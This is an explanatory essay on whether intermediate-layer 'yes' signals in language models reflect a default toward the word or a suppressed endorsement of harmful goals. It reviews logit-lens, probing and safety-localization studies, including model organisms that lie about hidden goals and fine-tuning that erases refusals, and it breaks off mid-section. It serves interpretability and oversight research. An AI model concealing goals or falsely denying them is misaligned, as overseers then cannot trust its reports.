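# Early "yes" signals in language models: default affirmation or endorsement of harmful goals?

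## What an early "yes" signal is and what it could mean

A language model computes its answer in stages called layers. Researchers can decode the model's intermediate state after any layer into the word the model would be most likely to output if the computation stopped there. On yes-or-no questions, a model sometimes leans towards "yes" at an intermediate layer but goes on to answer "no". This lean is called an early "yes" signal. It attracts attention in AI safety because, on a question such as "Do you want to deceive people?", it could be the trace of a concealed goal. It could also be a default tendency to affirm.

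In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a 64-layer model whether it wants to deceive people, and it answers "no" with near certainty. The researcher then decodes layer 55 and finds "yes" ranked above "no", but the order reverses by the last layer. The vgel.me blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* documents a similar rise and fall of "yes" on a different question in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The experimenter added an activity pattern for the concept "cat" to layers 21 to 42 while the model read an opening message, then removed it and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The model answered "no", yet the decoded probability of "yes" rose from about layer 52 and dropped only in the last two layers. A weaker version of the same rise appeared in a control run with no injection, where "no" was the right answer, so the rise alone doesn't show that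 the model suppressed a true answer.

A "yes" signal is "early" here if it appears before the answer, even if that is at layer 52 of 64, four-fifths of the way through the model. "Early layers" means roughly the first third of a model, "late layers" the last tenth, and "middle layers" those in between.

### From layers to a yes-no margin

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token position. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $f$ is what the next layer has learned to compute, then

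$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + f(h^{(\ell)}).$$

The layer can also draw on vectors at earlier positions, which this shorthand leaves out. The running vector is called the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. The model scores possible next tokens only after the last layer, when a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

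Nothing prevents a researcher from applying that last step sooner. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did so in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, which gave the technique its name, the logit lens ("logit" is the technical word for a score). For a token $X$ and a layer $\ell$, the lens gives

$$P^{(\ell)}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)_X,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. At the last layer the formula returns the model's actual output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this for every prompt.

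In GPT-2, the guesses decoded from successive layers tended to go from nonsense, to words of roughly the right kind, to good guesses. Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate layer completed the last word as "autoreceptor" before later layers settled on "autoregressive". The earlier guess is not evidence of a hidden belief that GPT-3 is a receptor. Sometimes there is no guess to read. In the 28-layer model studied in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the target word stayed near zero from layer 0 to layer 21.

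For a yes-or-no question the useful quantity is the yes-no margin, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" at a given layer, taken at the position just before the answer:

$$m^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{score}^{(\ell)}(\text{yes}) - \mathrm{score}^{(\ell)}(\text{no}) = \ln\frac{P^{(\ell)}(\text{yes})}{P^{(\ell)}(\text{no})}.$$

A margin above zero means "yes" is ahead. The word has several forms, each with its own token, and vgel.me adds up five of them, including the Chinese 是.

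"Leaning yes" can mean that the margin is above zero or only that it is higher than in some control. At the final output of the "cat" experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522% and the margin from about −6.5 to about −5.3. "Yes" became three and a half times as likely but remained far less likely than "no". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran similar injections on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and decoded the trials in which the models denied noticing anything. In middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its control value, before late layers reduced it. That is a rise of 2.3 to 6.9 in the margin, and whether it makes "yes" more likely than "no" depends on the margin in the control.

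The yes-no margin also cannot represent "neither". *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) encounters the same problem with a similar two-way score. Sampled answers can fall outside both options, but a score that compares only two labels cannot show this. A layer that has computed nothing about deception will still have a margin, and it will almost never be exactly zero.

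### Agreement, recognition and endorsement

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Someone who answers "yes" to both "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties" is acquiescing, at least in part. A stance, by contrast, is the part of an answer that depends on the content and reverses when the question is reversed.

Endorsement requires more than a stance. In the working definition used from here on, a model endorses a goal if it has a stance in favour of the goal that is attributable to the model itself, holds across wordings and affects what the model does. The first condition excludes cases such as writing dialogue for a con artist, where the model must represent a desire to deceive but the desire is the character's.

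Philosophers have proposed comparable tests for belief. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) adopts four of them from Herrmann and Levinstein. Under these tests, an internal representation counts as a belief if it is accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent under rephrasing, uniform across subject areas and used to produce the output. The coherence and use tests apply fairly directly to goals. The accuracy test does not, which is a real limitation. A researcher can check a reading of "Is Istanbul in Ghana?" against an atlas, but has no independent record of a model's goals to check a reading against.

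Much of what researchers can read inside a model shows only that it recognizes an idea, not that it endorses it. A model has to represent deception to sensibly answer "no" to a question about deceiving people. *SafeDepth* (2026) shows that recognition and behavior are only loosely connected. At each layer, the study trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect harmful intent in a request. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 detected danger, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In a few other cases, the probe also detected danger, and skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into compliance.

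Knowledge can produce an inner "yes" too. Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen3-32B whether it had knowledge of matters such as how people construct jailbreak prompts (inputs that get round a model's safety training). On the questions where the model denied it, their best classifier put the probability that the true answer was "yes" close to one. The model's internal signal thus differed from its stated answer on a safety-relevant subject, but this doesn't show whether the model wanted to use the knowledge. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge the same care more generally about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

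### Four readings of the same number

A positive margin at a middle layer, followed by a final "no", has four serious explanations.

- Word default: the layer favours the word "yes" as such, whatever "yes" would mean in the question.
- Acceptance before evaluation: the model provisionally affirms whatever the question proposes, and rejects it only once later layers have assessed it.
- Suppressed endorsement: the model has a stance in favour of the goal, and later layers keep that stance out of the answer.
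- Reading artefact: the lens misreads the layer, whose vector need not yet be in the format that the unembedding expects.

Models do not simply inherit the human tendency to acquiesce, so we can't assume that an early "yes" is a default affirmation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a systematic lean towards agreeing and did not find one. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a bias towards "no" on plain questions for every combination of model and language it tested. Both papers concern final answers, so a middle layer could still lean towards "yes", but that would need evidence.

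One question cannot decide between the four readings, however many layers a researcher decodes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, explains the difficulty for final answers: in a "yes", the verdict, the answer word and often the printed position of the option all coincide in a single token. An intermediate layer adds the possibility of a misreading. Leaving position aside, and treating the influences as if they simply added up, the margin on "Do you want to deceive people?" is

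$$m = s + w + a + e,$$

with $s$ for the stance in favour of deceiving, $w$ for the pull of the word "yes", $a$ for the pull towards affirming whatever is proposed, and $e$ for the error of the lens. There is one measurement and there are four unknowns.

A reversed question helps, which is why survey designers balance their items. On "Do you want to be honest with people?" the stance changes sign and, if all goes well, nothing else does:

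$$m' = -s + w + a + e.$$

Suppose the margins at some layer are +3 for deceiving people and +5 for honesty. Half the difference gives a stance of −1, and half the sum gives +4 for the other three terms together. The layer leans "yes" on deceiving people even though its stance is against it, so someone who asked only about deceiving would have reported the opposite stance. If the margins were +3 and −3, the stance would be +3 and worry would be reasonable. That still wouldn't establish endorsement, which also depends on whose stance it is and how it affects behaviour.

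The arithmetic is idealised, because the influences may interact and the lens's error may differ between the two questions. The reversed question also doesn't separate $w$, $a$ and $e$ from one another. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to separate the word from the affirmation. A pull towards affirming that remains after this change is called verdict attachment. Acceptance before evaluation would produce verdict attachment at an intermediate layer, but Huang measured it only in final answers.

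### What researchers have tested directly

The best-documented early "yes" signals come from questions about injected thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen 32B model denied an injection even though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Late layers can therefore suppress an accurate "yes". This is about the best support, by analogy, for the idea that they also suppress endorsement of harmful goals.

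It is still an analogy, because "yes, I detect something" reports an event and doesn't approve of anything. A variant of the experiment on vgel.me comes closer to harmful content by using a misaligned version of the model, fine-tuned on insecure code, to process the opening message. The final probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.006%, again after a late drop. But the question was still about an injected thought, so this "yes" did not admit a harmful aim either.

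In other cases, late layers correct an earlier error. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, used 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one element, such as a negation, which reverses the correct answer. Many models favoured the wrong answer somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through their layers, and late layers then corrected it. Moving a middle-layer state into a neutral context made the model produce the wrong word, so this preference was not purely an artefact of the lens. Late layers can also introduce agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for models that favour the correct answer midway and then switch to the user's, and reports that this pattern depends on model size, with no sign of a late override in Llama-3.1-70B. A late reversal alone is therefore poor evidence that the earlier answer was the sincere one.

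The most direct work on hidden goals does not use the lens. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known goal or fault so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe told the two apart with an AUC of 99.5%, meaning it would rank a random lie above a random honest denial 99.5% of the time. A concealed goal can evidently be detectable inside a model even when it does not show in the model's words. However, the probe detects statements the model takes to be false, and it reads six layers together, so it does not reveal whether an inner "yes" gave way to a "no".

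| Work | What the question is about | How it reads the layers | Check against a general lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| vgel.me | An injected thought | One at a time, with the lens | Unrelated questions whose answer is "no" |
| Lederman and Mahowald | An injected thought | One at a time, with the lens | Other questions whose answer is "no" |
| Kaiser and Enderby | The model's own sentience | A classifier at every layer, keeping the most accurate | Negated questions, and the same questions about humans |
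| Deng | Short contexts, not the model itself | One at a time, with the lens and transplanted states | Paired contexts that reverse the right answer |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The model's own hidden goal | Six layers together | The same denial from a model without the goal |

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to combine asking a model about its own harmful goals, reading the answer layer by layer, and wording the questions so that "yes" expresses the goal in only half of them.

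## The case that the signal is a default for the word "yes"

The least alarming explanation is that the early "yes" is a default unrelated to deception. When a question calls for "yes" or "no", a model narrows the next word to those two candidates well before it works out which is right. If an intermediate layer already favours those two words but has not yet worked out what the question means, its preference for "yes" can't depend on what the question proposes. The same layer should favour "yes" on "Do you want to deceive people?", "Do you want to be honest with people?" and "Is Istanbul in Ghana?"

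### Answer words come before answers

The best layer-level support for this view comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which decoded four open models of up to 8 billion parameters with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a separate correction for each layer. On snippets of Wikipedia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with 33% of its final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses. Without information about the context, the best strategy is to guess a very common token.

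"Yes" is not one of the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, so that result alone doesn't predict an early "yes". A second experiment is more relevant. Gupta and colleagues gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them only in the second half. On the review task, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. If "yes" and "no" behave like "positive" and "negative", an early "yes" followed by a final "no" is ordinary.

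The two phases also show up in the model's answers, so they are not just a product of the lens. The researchers copied the internal state from a review question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. At layers after the transition between phases, it answered "positive" or "negative", even though the question offered neither.

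Models also take several layers to assemble meaning. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced phrases such as "not gas" through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly at the position of the negated phrase. But the combined meaning, "solid" for "not gas", reached the answer position mainly around layer 14. If yes-or-no questions work the same way, a negation in the question would barely affect a margin read at layer 8.

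In the same study, other components around layer 17 push the model back towards the answer that ignores the "not", which is how models come to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of plain prompts and 50.5% of negated ones. Disabling the later attention components, which bring in information from earlier words, raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%. A simple word association can therefore affect the answer after the model has combined the words' meanings, so a "yes" at layer 20 is not necessarily left over from a stage before comprehension.

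A default based on word statistics should also be fairly small. If "yes" follows a certain kind of question a fraction $p$ of the time, the margin that reflects this is

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If "yes" follows 75% of such questions ($p = 0.75$), the margin is 1.1. A margin of 3 would require about 95%. These figures are only a rough guide, because logit-lens scores at middle layers are not calibrated probabilities. A constant default cancels when researchers compare a reading with a control at the same layer, so it can't explain the rises over control in Lederman and Mahowald's injection experiments. It could still explain any lean towards "yes" in the control itself.

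### Why people agree regardless of content

More than a hundred studies have found that some survey respondents agree with almost any assertion. In a 1999 review, Jon Krosnick put the average effect at about 10%. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) shows that this tendency can distort both the estimated share of people who hold a belief and the correlations between beliefs.

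One explanation comes from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in the 1940s used the term "response set" for a habit that makes someone answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. For example, students who don't know the answer to a true-false item guess "true" more often than "false". Response sets matter most when an item is hard or ambiguous, because the content then has little influence on the answer.

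Krosnick's own explanation is satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and reports it. A tired or uninterested respondent cuts this process short. Because reasons to agree with a statement tend to come to mind first, stopping early favours agreement. This is close to the theory that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it, which predicts that they will accept the proposal, not that they will prefer the word "yes".

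A third explanation is deference. A statement in a questionnaire can sound like the researcher's own view, and some respondents agree out of politeness or because they think the researcher knows better.

Cronbach's explanation applies most easily to language models. It requires only a learned preference between two answers that shows when the content provides little guidance, as at an early layer. Satisficing applies less directly, because a standard model runs through all its layers whatever the question and can't stop early. The researcher stops early instead, by decoding an answer at layer 20, before the model has produced its output.

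Developers train chat models on human ratings, which could reward deferring to the user. But a "yes" learned this way would depend on what the user seems to believe, so it would reflect a pull towards the proposal rather than the word "yes". The next studies also don't suggest that chat training is the main source of a lean in models' final answers.

### What models do when researchers look for a default

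Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They reworded 176 two-option survey questions to suggest one of the options. For example, a question about whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" They drew 50 answers to each version from nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and measured how much more often the models chose the suggested option after the rewording. No model matched the human pattern across the five survey biases they studied, including acquiescence. Typing errors that don't affect people's answers shifted the answers of every model. The Llama 2 base models reacted more to rewording than the versions trained on human feedback, which is the opposite of what would happen if chat training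 had taught the models to defer.

These models are now old, and "wouldn't you agree" is a poor test phrase because it already leads toward a "yes". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) show how much phrasing can matter in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. When they changed "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" to use "not correct" and "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%, although the right answers stayed the same.

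Bhatt and Ivanova designed their 2025 study, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, to find out why people say "yes". People may do so because of social pressure, or because "yes" is the more common answer in the language they hear and so becomes their default. If this second, distributional explanation is right, language models should lean "yes" too, because they learn from the distribution of text.

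One study tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of questions, each with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. One set asked about properties of things ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?") and the other about short scenarios. The bias score is the number of times a model answers "yes" minus the number of times it answers "no", divided by the number of questions. Without examples in the prompt, all four families answered "yes" more often than "no" on the first set, but three of the four answered "no" more often on the second. Adding two worked examples reversed the direction of the bias in some families. Instruction-tuned models had less bias than their base versions in every condition, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

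Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human lean toward "yes" is mainly social. Their result rules out a single fixed preference for "yes" in the final answers of the models tested, but not a preference that varies with the kind of question. Models could pick up such a preference from the statistics of their training text, because they learn which words follow which contexts, not just how common each word is.

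The evidence for a default "no" in English is weaker than it looks. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on 3,394 English items, a similar number of Polish items and a smaller German set, wording each item in several ways. For example, a neutral version asks whether a contract clause is valid or void, while others ask "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models gave 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "void" in the plain yes-or-no version than in the neutral one. The paper concludes that the models favour "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

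The published counts for the "disagree" version support a different conclusion. In that version, "no" means that the clause is valid, but the paper compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers in the neutral version. The equivalent neutral answer is "valid", and all five models answered "no" less often than they had answered "valid". GPT-4o gave 2,129 "valid" answers in the neutral version and 1,476 "no" answers in the "disagree" version.

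Combining the "agree" and "disagree" versions gives a cleaner test. A model that answers purely by content says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so its overall share of "yes" is 50%. The paper's counts give these shares:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
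| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Most of these lean towards "yes". In English, Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, though consistent answers would have meant saying "yes" to 62% of the latter. This doesn't demonstrate a preference for the word, because being asked "Do you disagree?" may make a model look for faults in the clause, and "disagree that it is valid" is harder to process than a plain question. The study also used only legal texts. But it provides little evidence that models default to "no".

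Hasan and colleagues provide better evidence that a model's default can be either "yes" or "no". They wrote 14,320 questions about what follows from sentences containing words like "probably" and "might", and put them to 29 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or reduced where possible. Their bias score is accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose answer is "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores +1. Scores ranged from +0.84 to −0.66, and only nine models beat chance on both kinds of question. Even within one family, Qwen3, the direction of one model's bias did not predict that of the next. The score was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion.

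### Subtracting the default

If a default exists apart from the content, it should be possible to measure it with the content taken out. Zhao and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name contextual calibration. The researcher gives the model an empty input, such as "N/A" where the question should be, and records the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Dividing the probabilities for a real question $q$ by these content-free ones amounts to subtracting one margin from another:

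$$m_{\text{cal}}(q) = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q)\,/\,P(\text{yes}\mid \text{N/A})}{P(\text{no}\mid q)\,/\,P(\text{no}\mid \text{N/A})} = m(q) - m(\text{N/A}).$$

The formula also applies at an intermediate layer. Suppose the margin at some layer is +3 on "Do you want to deceive people?" and +4 on "N/A" in the same format. The calibrated margin is −1, so the apparent "yes" becomes a weak "no". But an empty input like "N/A" proposes nothing, so this calibration may miss a tendency to affirm proposals. It would mainly correct for the preference for the word "yes" and any lens error that is the same for every input.

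In practice, the empty input often gives the wrong correction. Bhatt and Ivanova tried a similar method, subtracting the scores that "yes" and "no" receive at the start of a text. A perfect correction would change the average bias by −100%. Theirs changed it by between −56% and −208%, where −208% means the bias reversed and became slightly larger than before. Subtracting the average margin over a balanced sample of questions from the same set worked much better, with changes between −91% and −106%.

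Bhatt and Ivanova's follow-up, *RBCorr* (2026), used about 100 balanced questions to estimate the correction. On a reading-comprehension set, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions, although half of them called for the other, and its accuracy was 59%. The correction raised accuracy to about 88%, compared with 71% for the "N/A" method. The model's scores already separated the two kinds of question quite well, but its default toward one answer kept this from showing in its responses.

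The corrections rarely transfer. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Corrections taken from another model in the same family or from another prompt format succeeded in 10.4% of cases, and those from another dataset in 21.9%. So the default depends on the topic and the format, though not on the right answer to each question, which means it isn't strictly content-free. A correction estimated from geography questions may be wrong for questions about deception, and one estimated from final answers may be wrong for layer 20.

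### A "yes" mechanism in the last layers

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for a default "yes" in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The study worked mainly on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Attention determines how much each position in the input contributes when a layer gathers information. In these models, a large share of attention goes to the start marker and standard system message that come before the image, which carry almost no information about the question.

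The researchers redistributed this attention to the image and the question in layers 25 to 32 of the 32-layer language component. On a benchmark where "yes" is right 42% of the time, the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6%. Giving all of the attention to the question lowered the share to 39.1%. Removing the attention without redistributing it made almost no difference, so the wasted attention matters mainly because it leaves too little for the image and the question. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model defaults to "yes" when its representation of the input is too coarse to determine the answer.

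This resembles a response set, but it comes from the last eight layers, where the signal at issue usually fades, so it does not explain an early "yes". Chan and colleagues also leave open whether text-only models work this way. On one benchmark that depends more on recognising familiar things than on fine detail, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8%.

### The objection that many models lean towards "no"

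Models do not universally default to "yes". The 12 models in *RBCorr* leaned moderately towards "no" on its yes-or-no questions. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a lean towards "no" on complex reasoning tasks, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* found the same lean on plain moral questions. If models so often default to "no", a default seems a poor explanation for an early "yes".

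The default view requires only that a model's preference at the layer in question not depend on what the question proposes. That preference can be for "yes" in some models and "no" in others. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the bias on moral questions to these superficial features rather than to shifts in judgement. The preference can also vary within a model. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the leading option on multiple-choice questions kept changing from layer to layer, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

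If the default can favor either "yes" or "no" in any model and at any layer, it can fit every result after the fact. It explains the signal only if a separate measurement shows that it has the right sign and size. Nearly all measurements so far are of final answers. The layer-by-layer evidence comes from small models and from answer words like "positive" and "A", so it makes an early default for "yes" plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

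If the signal is a default for the word "yes", the deception and honesty questions should get about the same margin at a given layer, and neutral labels should remove the lean toward "yes". If the deception question scores clearly higher, a default for the word can't account for the difference.

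## The case that the signal is an endorsement that later layers suppress

If the deception question does get a clearly higher margin than the honesty question at some middle layer, the most worrying explanation is that the model favours deceiving people and its later layers keep this out of the answer. Ordinary training could produce such a model. It might first learn the preference from text written by people who approve of deception. Developers would then train it to answer safely, but because this training rewards only the answers, a correction near the output could be enough, and the earlier preference would remain.

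Several studies support parts of this account, though none concludes that a model endorses harmful goals. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Who's asking?* (2024) that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers rather than reducing harmful capabilities throughout the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe safety training as a kind of routing in which the model keeps its representations of harmful content and learns to connect them to refusals. Deng provides the most direct evidence that a middle layer can favour one answer and the last layer its opposite.

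### A lean towards the wrong answer midway

Of Deng's 278 pairs of contexts, 200 reverse a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 concern permission. Some pairs involve harm, law, deception, security or trust, which is why Deng describes the wrong answer as often unsafe. The published results pool all the pairs, so it's unclear whether results differ for the safety-related ones.

Both contexts in a pair, $a$ and $b$, have the same two candidate answers. At each layer, Deng takes the margin between the two answers in each context and subtracts one margin from the other:

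$$D^{(\ell)} = m_a^{(\ell)} - m_b^{(\ell)}.$$

This is called a difference in differences. The sign of $D$ at the last layer gives the model's decision. When that decision is right, any earlier layer where $D$ has the opposite sign favors the wrong decision. Deng measures the largest magnitude that $D$ reaches with the opposite sign between 25% and 90% of the way through the model.

A constant preference for one word can't produce an excursion, because it adds the same amount to both margins and cancels in $D$. Take a made-up pair, "The contract permits sharing the file" and "The contract does not permit sharing the file", with the answers "allowed" and "forbidden". Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to the margin for "allowed" in any context, and the content then shifts the margin by −1 in the first context and +1 in the second. The margins are +2 and +4. The first margin alone would suggest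 that the layer represents the contract correctly. But $D$ is 2 − 4 = −2, because the content shifts the margin toward the wrong answer in both contexts.

The terms $w$, $a$ and $e$ in the earlier breakdown of a margin also cancel if they are equal in both contexts, leaving $2s$, where $s$ is the part of the score that follows the content. A layer that did not yet reflect the "not" would give a $D$ near zero, so an excursion means that the layer responds to the changed word, but in the wrong direction.

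Deng's transplants of middle-layer states confirmed the excursions in 12 models. This causal version of the measure is the one to use for comparing model families, since the plain logit lens greatly exaggerates the excursion in Llama. Deng applied it to models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

| Model | Change in the excursion after tuning | Statistically significant |
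|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | No |

In the larger Qwen2.5 models, tuning made the middle layers lean further towards the wrong answer. It had the opposite effect in Llama-3-8B, so this is not a general result of turning a model into an assistant. Deng attributes the effect to the particular training recipe.

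The table also fits the suppression account less well than it might seem to. If assistant training had hidden an old preference, the untuned models should express it openly. But they too gave the right final answer on at least 97% of pairs, and they also had excursions, so the correction was already present before assistant training.

The late layers do correct the middle layers. Deng scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Removing that contribution entirely lowered the 7B Qwen model's accuracy on the negation pairs only from 98% to 95%. Answers changed on 11.0% of the third of items with the largest excursions, and on none of the third with the smallest. On a second set of pairs, which test who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. Late layers therefore matter most where the middle layers lean toward the wrong answer, although most items with large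 excursions were still answered correctly without the late layers' full contribution.

Two of Deng's training experiments come closer to showing a suppressed preference. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B learned to reverse an existing preference, and both reached 100% accuracy within 150 training steps. Qwen still leaned strongly towards the old answer in its middle layers. It settled on its final answer 64% of the way through its layers, compared with 52% before the training. Deng calls this a "late-layer patch over an intact old preference". Llama settled slightly earlier than before, at 41% instead of 44%, which suggests that the training had changed the preference itself.

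In the second, Deng trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct answers alone. Its accuracy on new items rose to 100%, but its causal excursion nearly tripled, from 0.129 to 0.360. When the training also penalised wrong leanings in the middle layers, the excursion fell to 0.043 with the same accuracy. So training on answers alone can leave a model's middle layers further from its output than before, which would have to be possible for the suppression explanation to hold. None of these items concerned the model's own goals.

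### Late assembly without harmful content

The pairs about who did what to whom are a problem for the suppression explanation. If excursions were traces of suppressed unsafe preferences, they should be smallest on these pairs, which contain nothing harmful. A pair might contrast "The nurse thanked the pilot" with "The pilot thanked the nurse". But the excursions were larger than those on negation, at 0.47 against 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 against 0.05 in Llama-3-8B.

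Deng's explanation is that models assemble relations between words gradually and complete them in late layers. An early "yes" to "Do you want to deceive people?" could likewise be an unfinished answer.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how late some of the necessary information arrives. It compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". In Gemma 3-12B, the "not" first affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly at layers 8 to 11. It reached the position where the model forms its answer mainly at layers 22 to 25, about halfway through the model. A margin read at that position at layer 15 would therefore mostly reflect the question without its "not". Removing the average effect of negation at that position around layer 25 restored the original answer in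 up to 48.6% of cases.

Late layers do not always move a model towards the right answer. On negated prompts, later attention components hurt performance in Llama-3.1-8B and the five other models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The middle layers had better answers, which the later layers made worse.

Even when a question contains no negation, as in "Do you want to deceive people?", a layer has to register that deceiving is harmful before its "yes" can express approval of harm. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) examined where internal features separate safe from unsafe behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Layers 0 to 6 barely separated the two, while layers 15 to 23 did so almost completely. A "yes" at layer 5 of that model is therefore unlikely to be a judgement about harm. Deng's measure provides no evidence about early layers,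 because it leaves out the first quarter of the model. The suppression view is much more plausible for a signal in the middle layers than for one in the early layers.

### Where safety training takes effect

If late layers suppress an older preference, much of safety training's effect should appear in those layers. Guo and colleagues report the clearest evidence that it does. For harmful requests, they subtracted the score of the strongest compliance word from that of the strongest refusal word at each layer. In a safety-trained model, the refusal word scored higher on average only in the late layers, which fits an early "yes" followed by a "no". But the average covers only harmful requests, so a general habit of starting answers helpfully would produce the same pattern.

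Guo and colleagues then trained the model further on 100 harmless examples, after which it complied with most harmful requests. Refusal words still gained strength in the middle and late layers, but compliance words gained more. Copying the final-layer state from the original model into the altered one restored 96.9% of the original margin. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

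The number makes that inference look stronger than it is. The model computes its first output word from the final-layer state, so replacing that state should restore nearly the whole margin no matter which layer the change began in. Replacing the state at earlier layers had less effect, but this would also happen if many layers each contributed a little. The altered model also complied while retaining a refusal signal that its output no longer expressed, whereas the suppression view predicts a model that refuses while retaining an endorsement.

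*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) avoids this problem by copying weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from a safety-trained model into an otherwise matching model without that training. The researchers did this for two pairs of models, with 28 and 32 layers, and counted refusals on three sets of 30 harmful requests. Copying the last five layers produced 13 refusals out of 90 in one pair and none in the other. Copying the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, produced 63 and 42 refusals, respectively.

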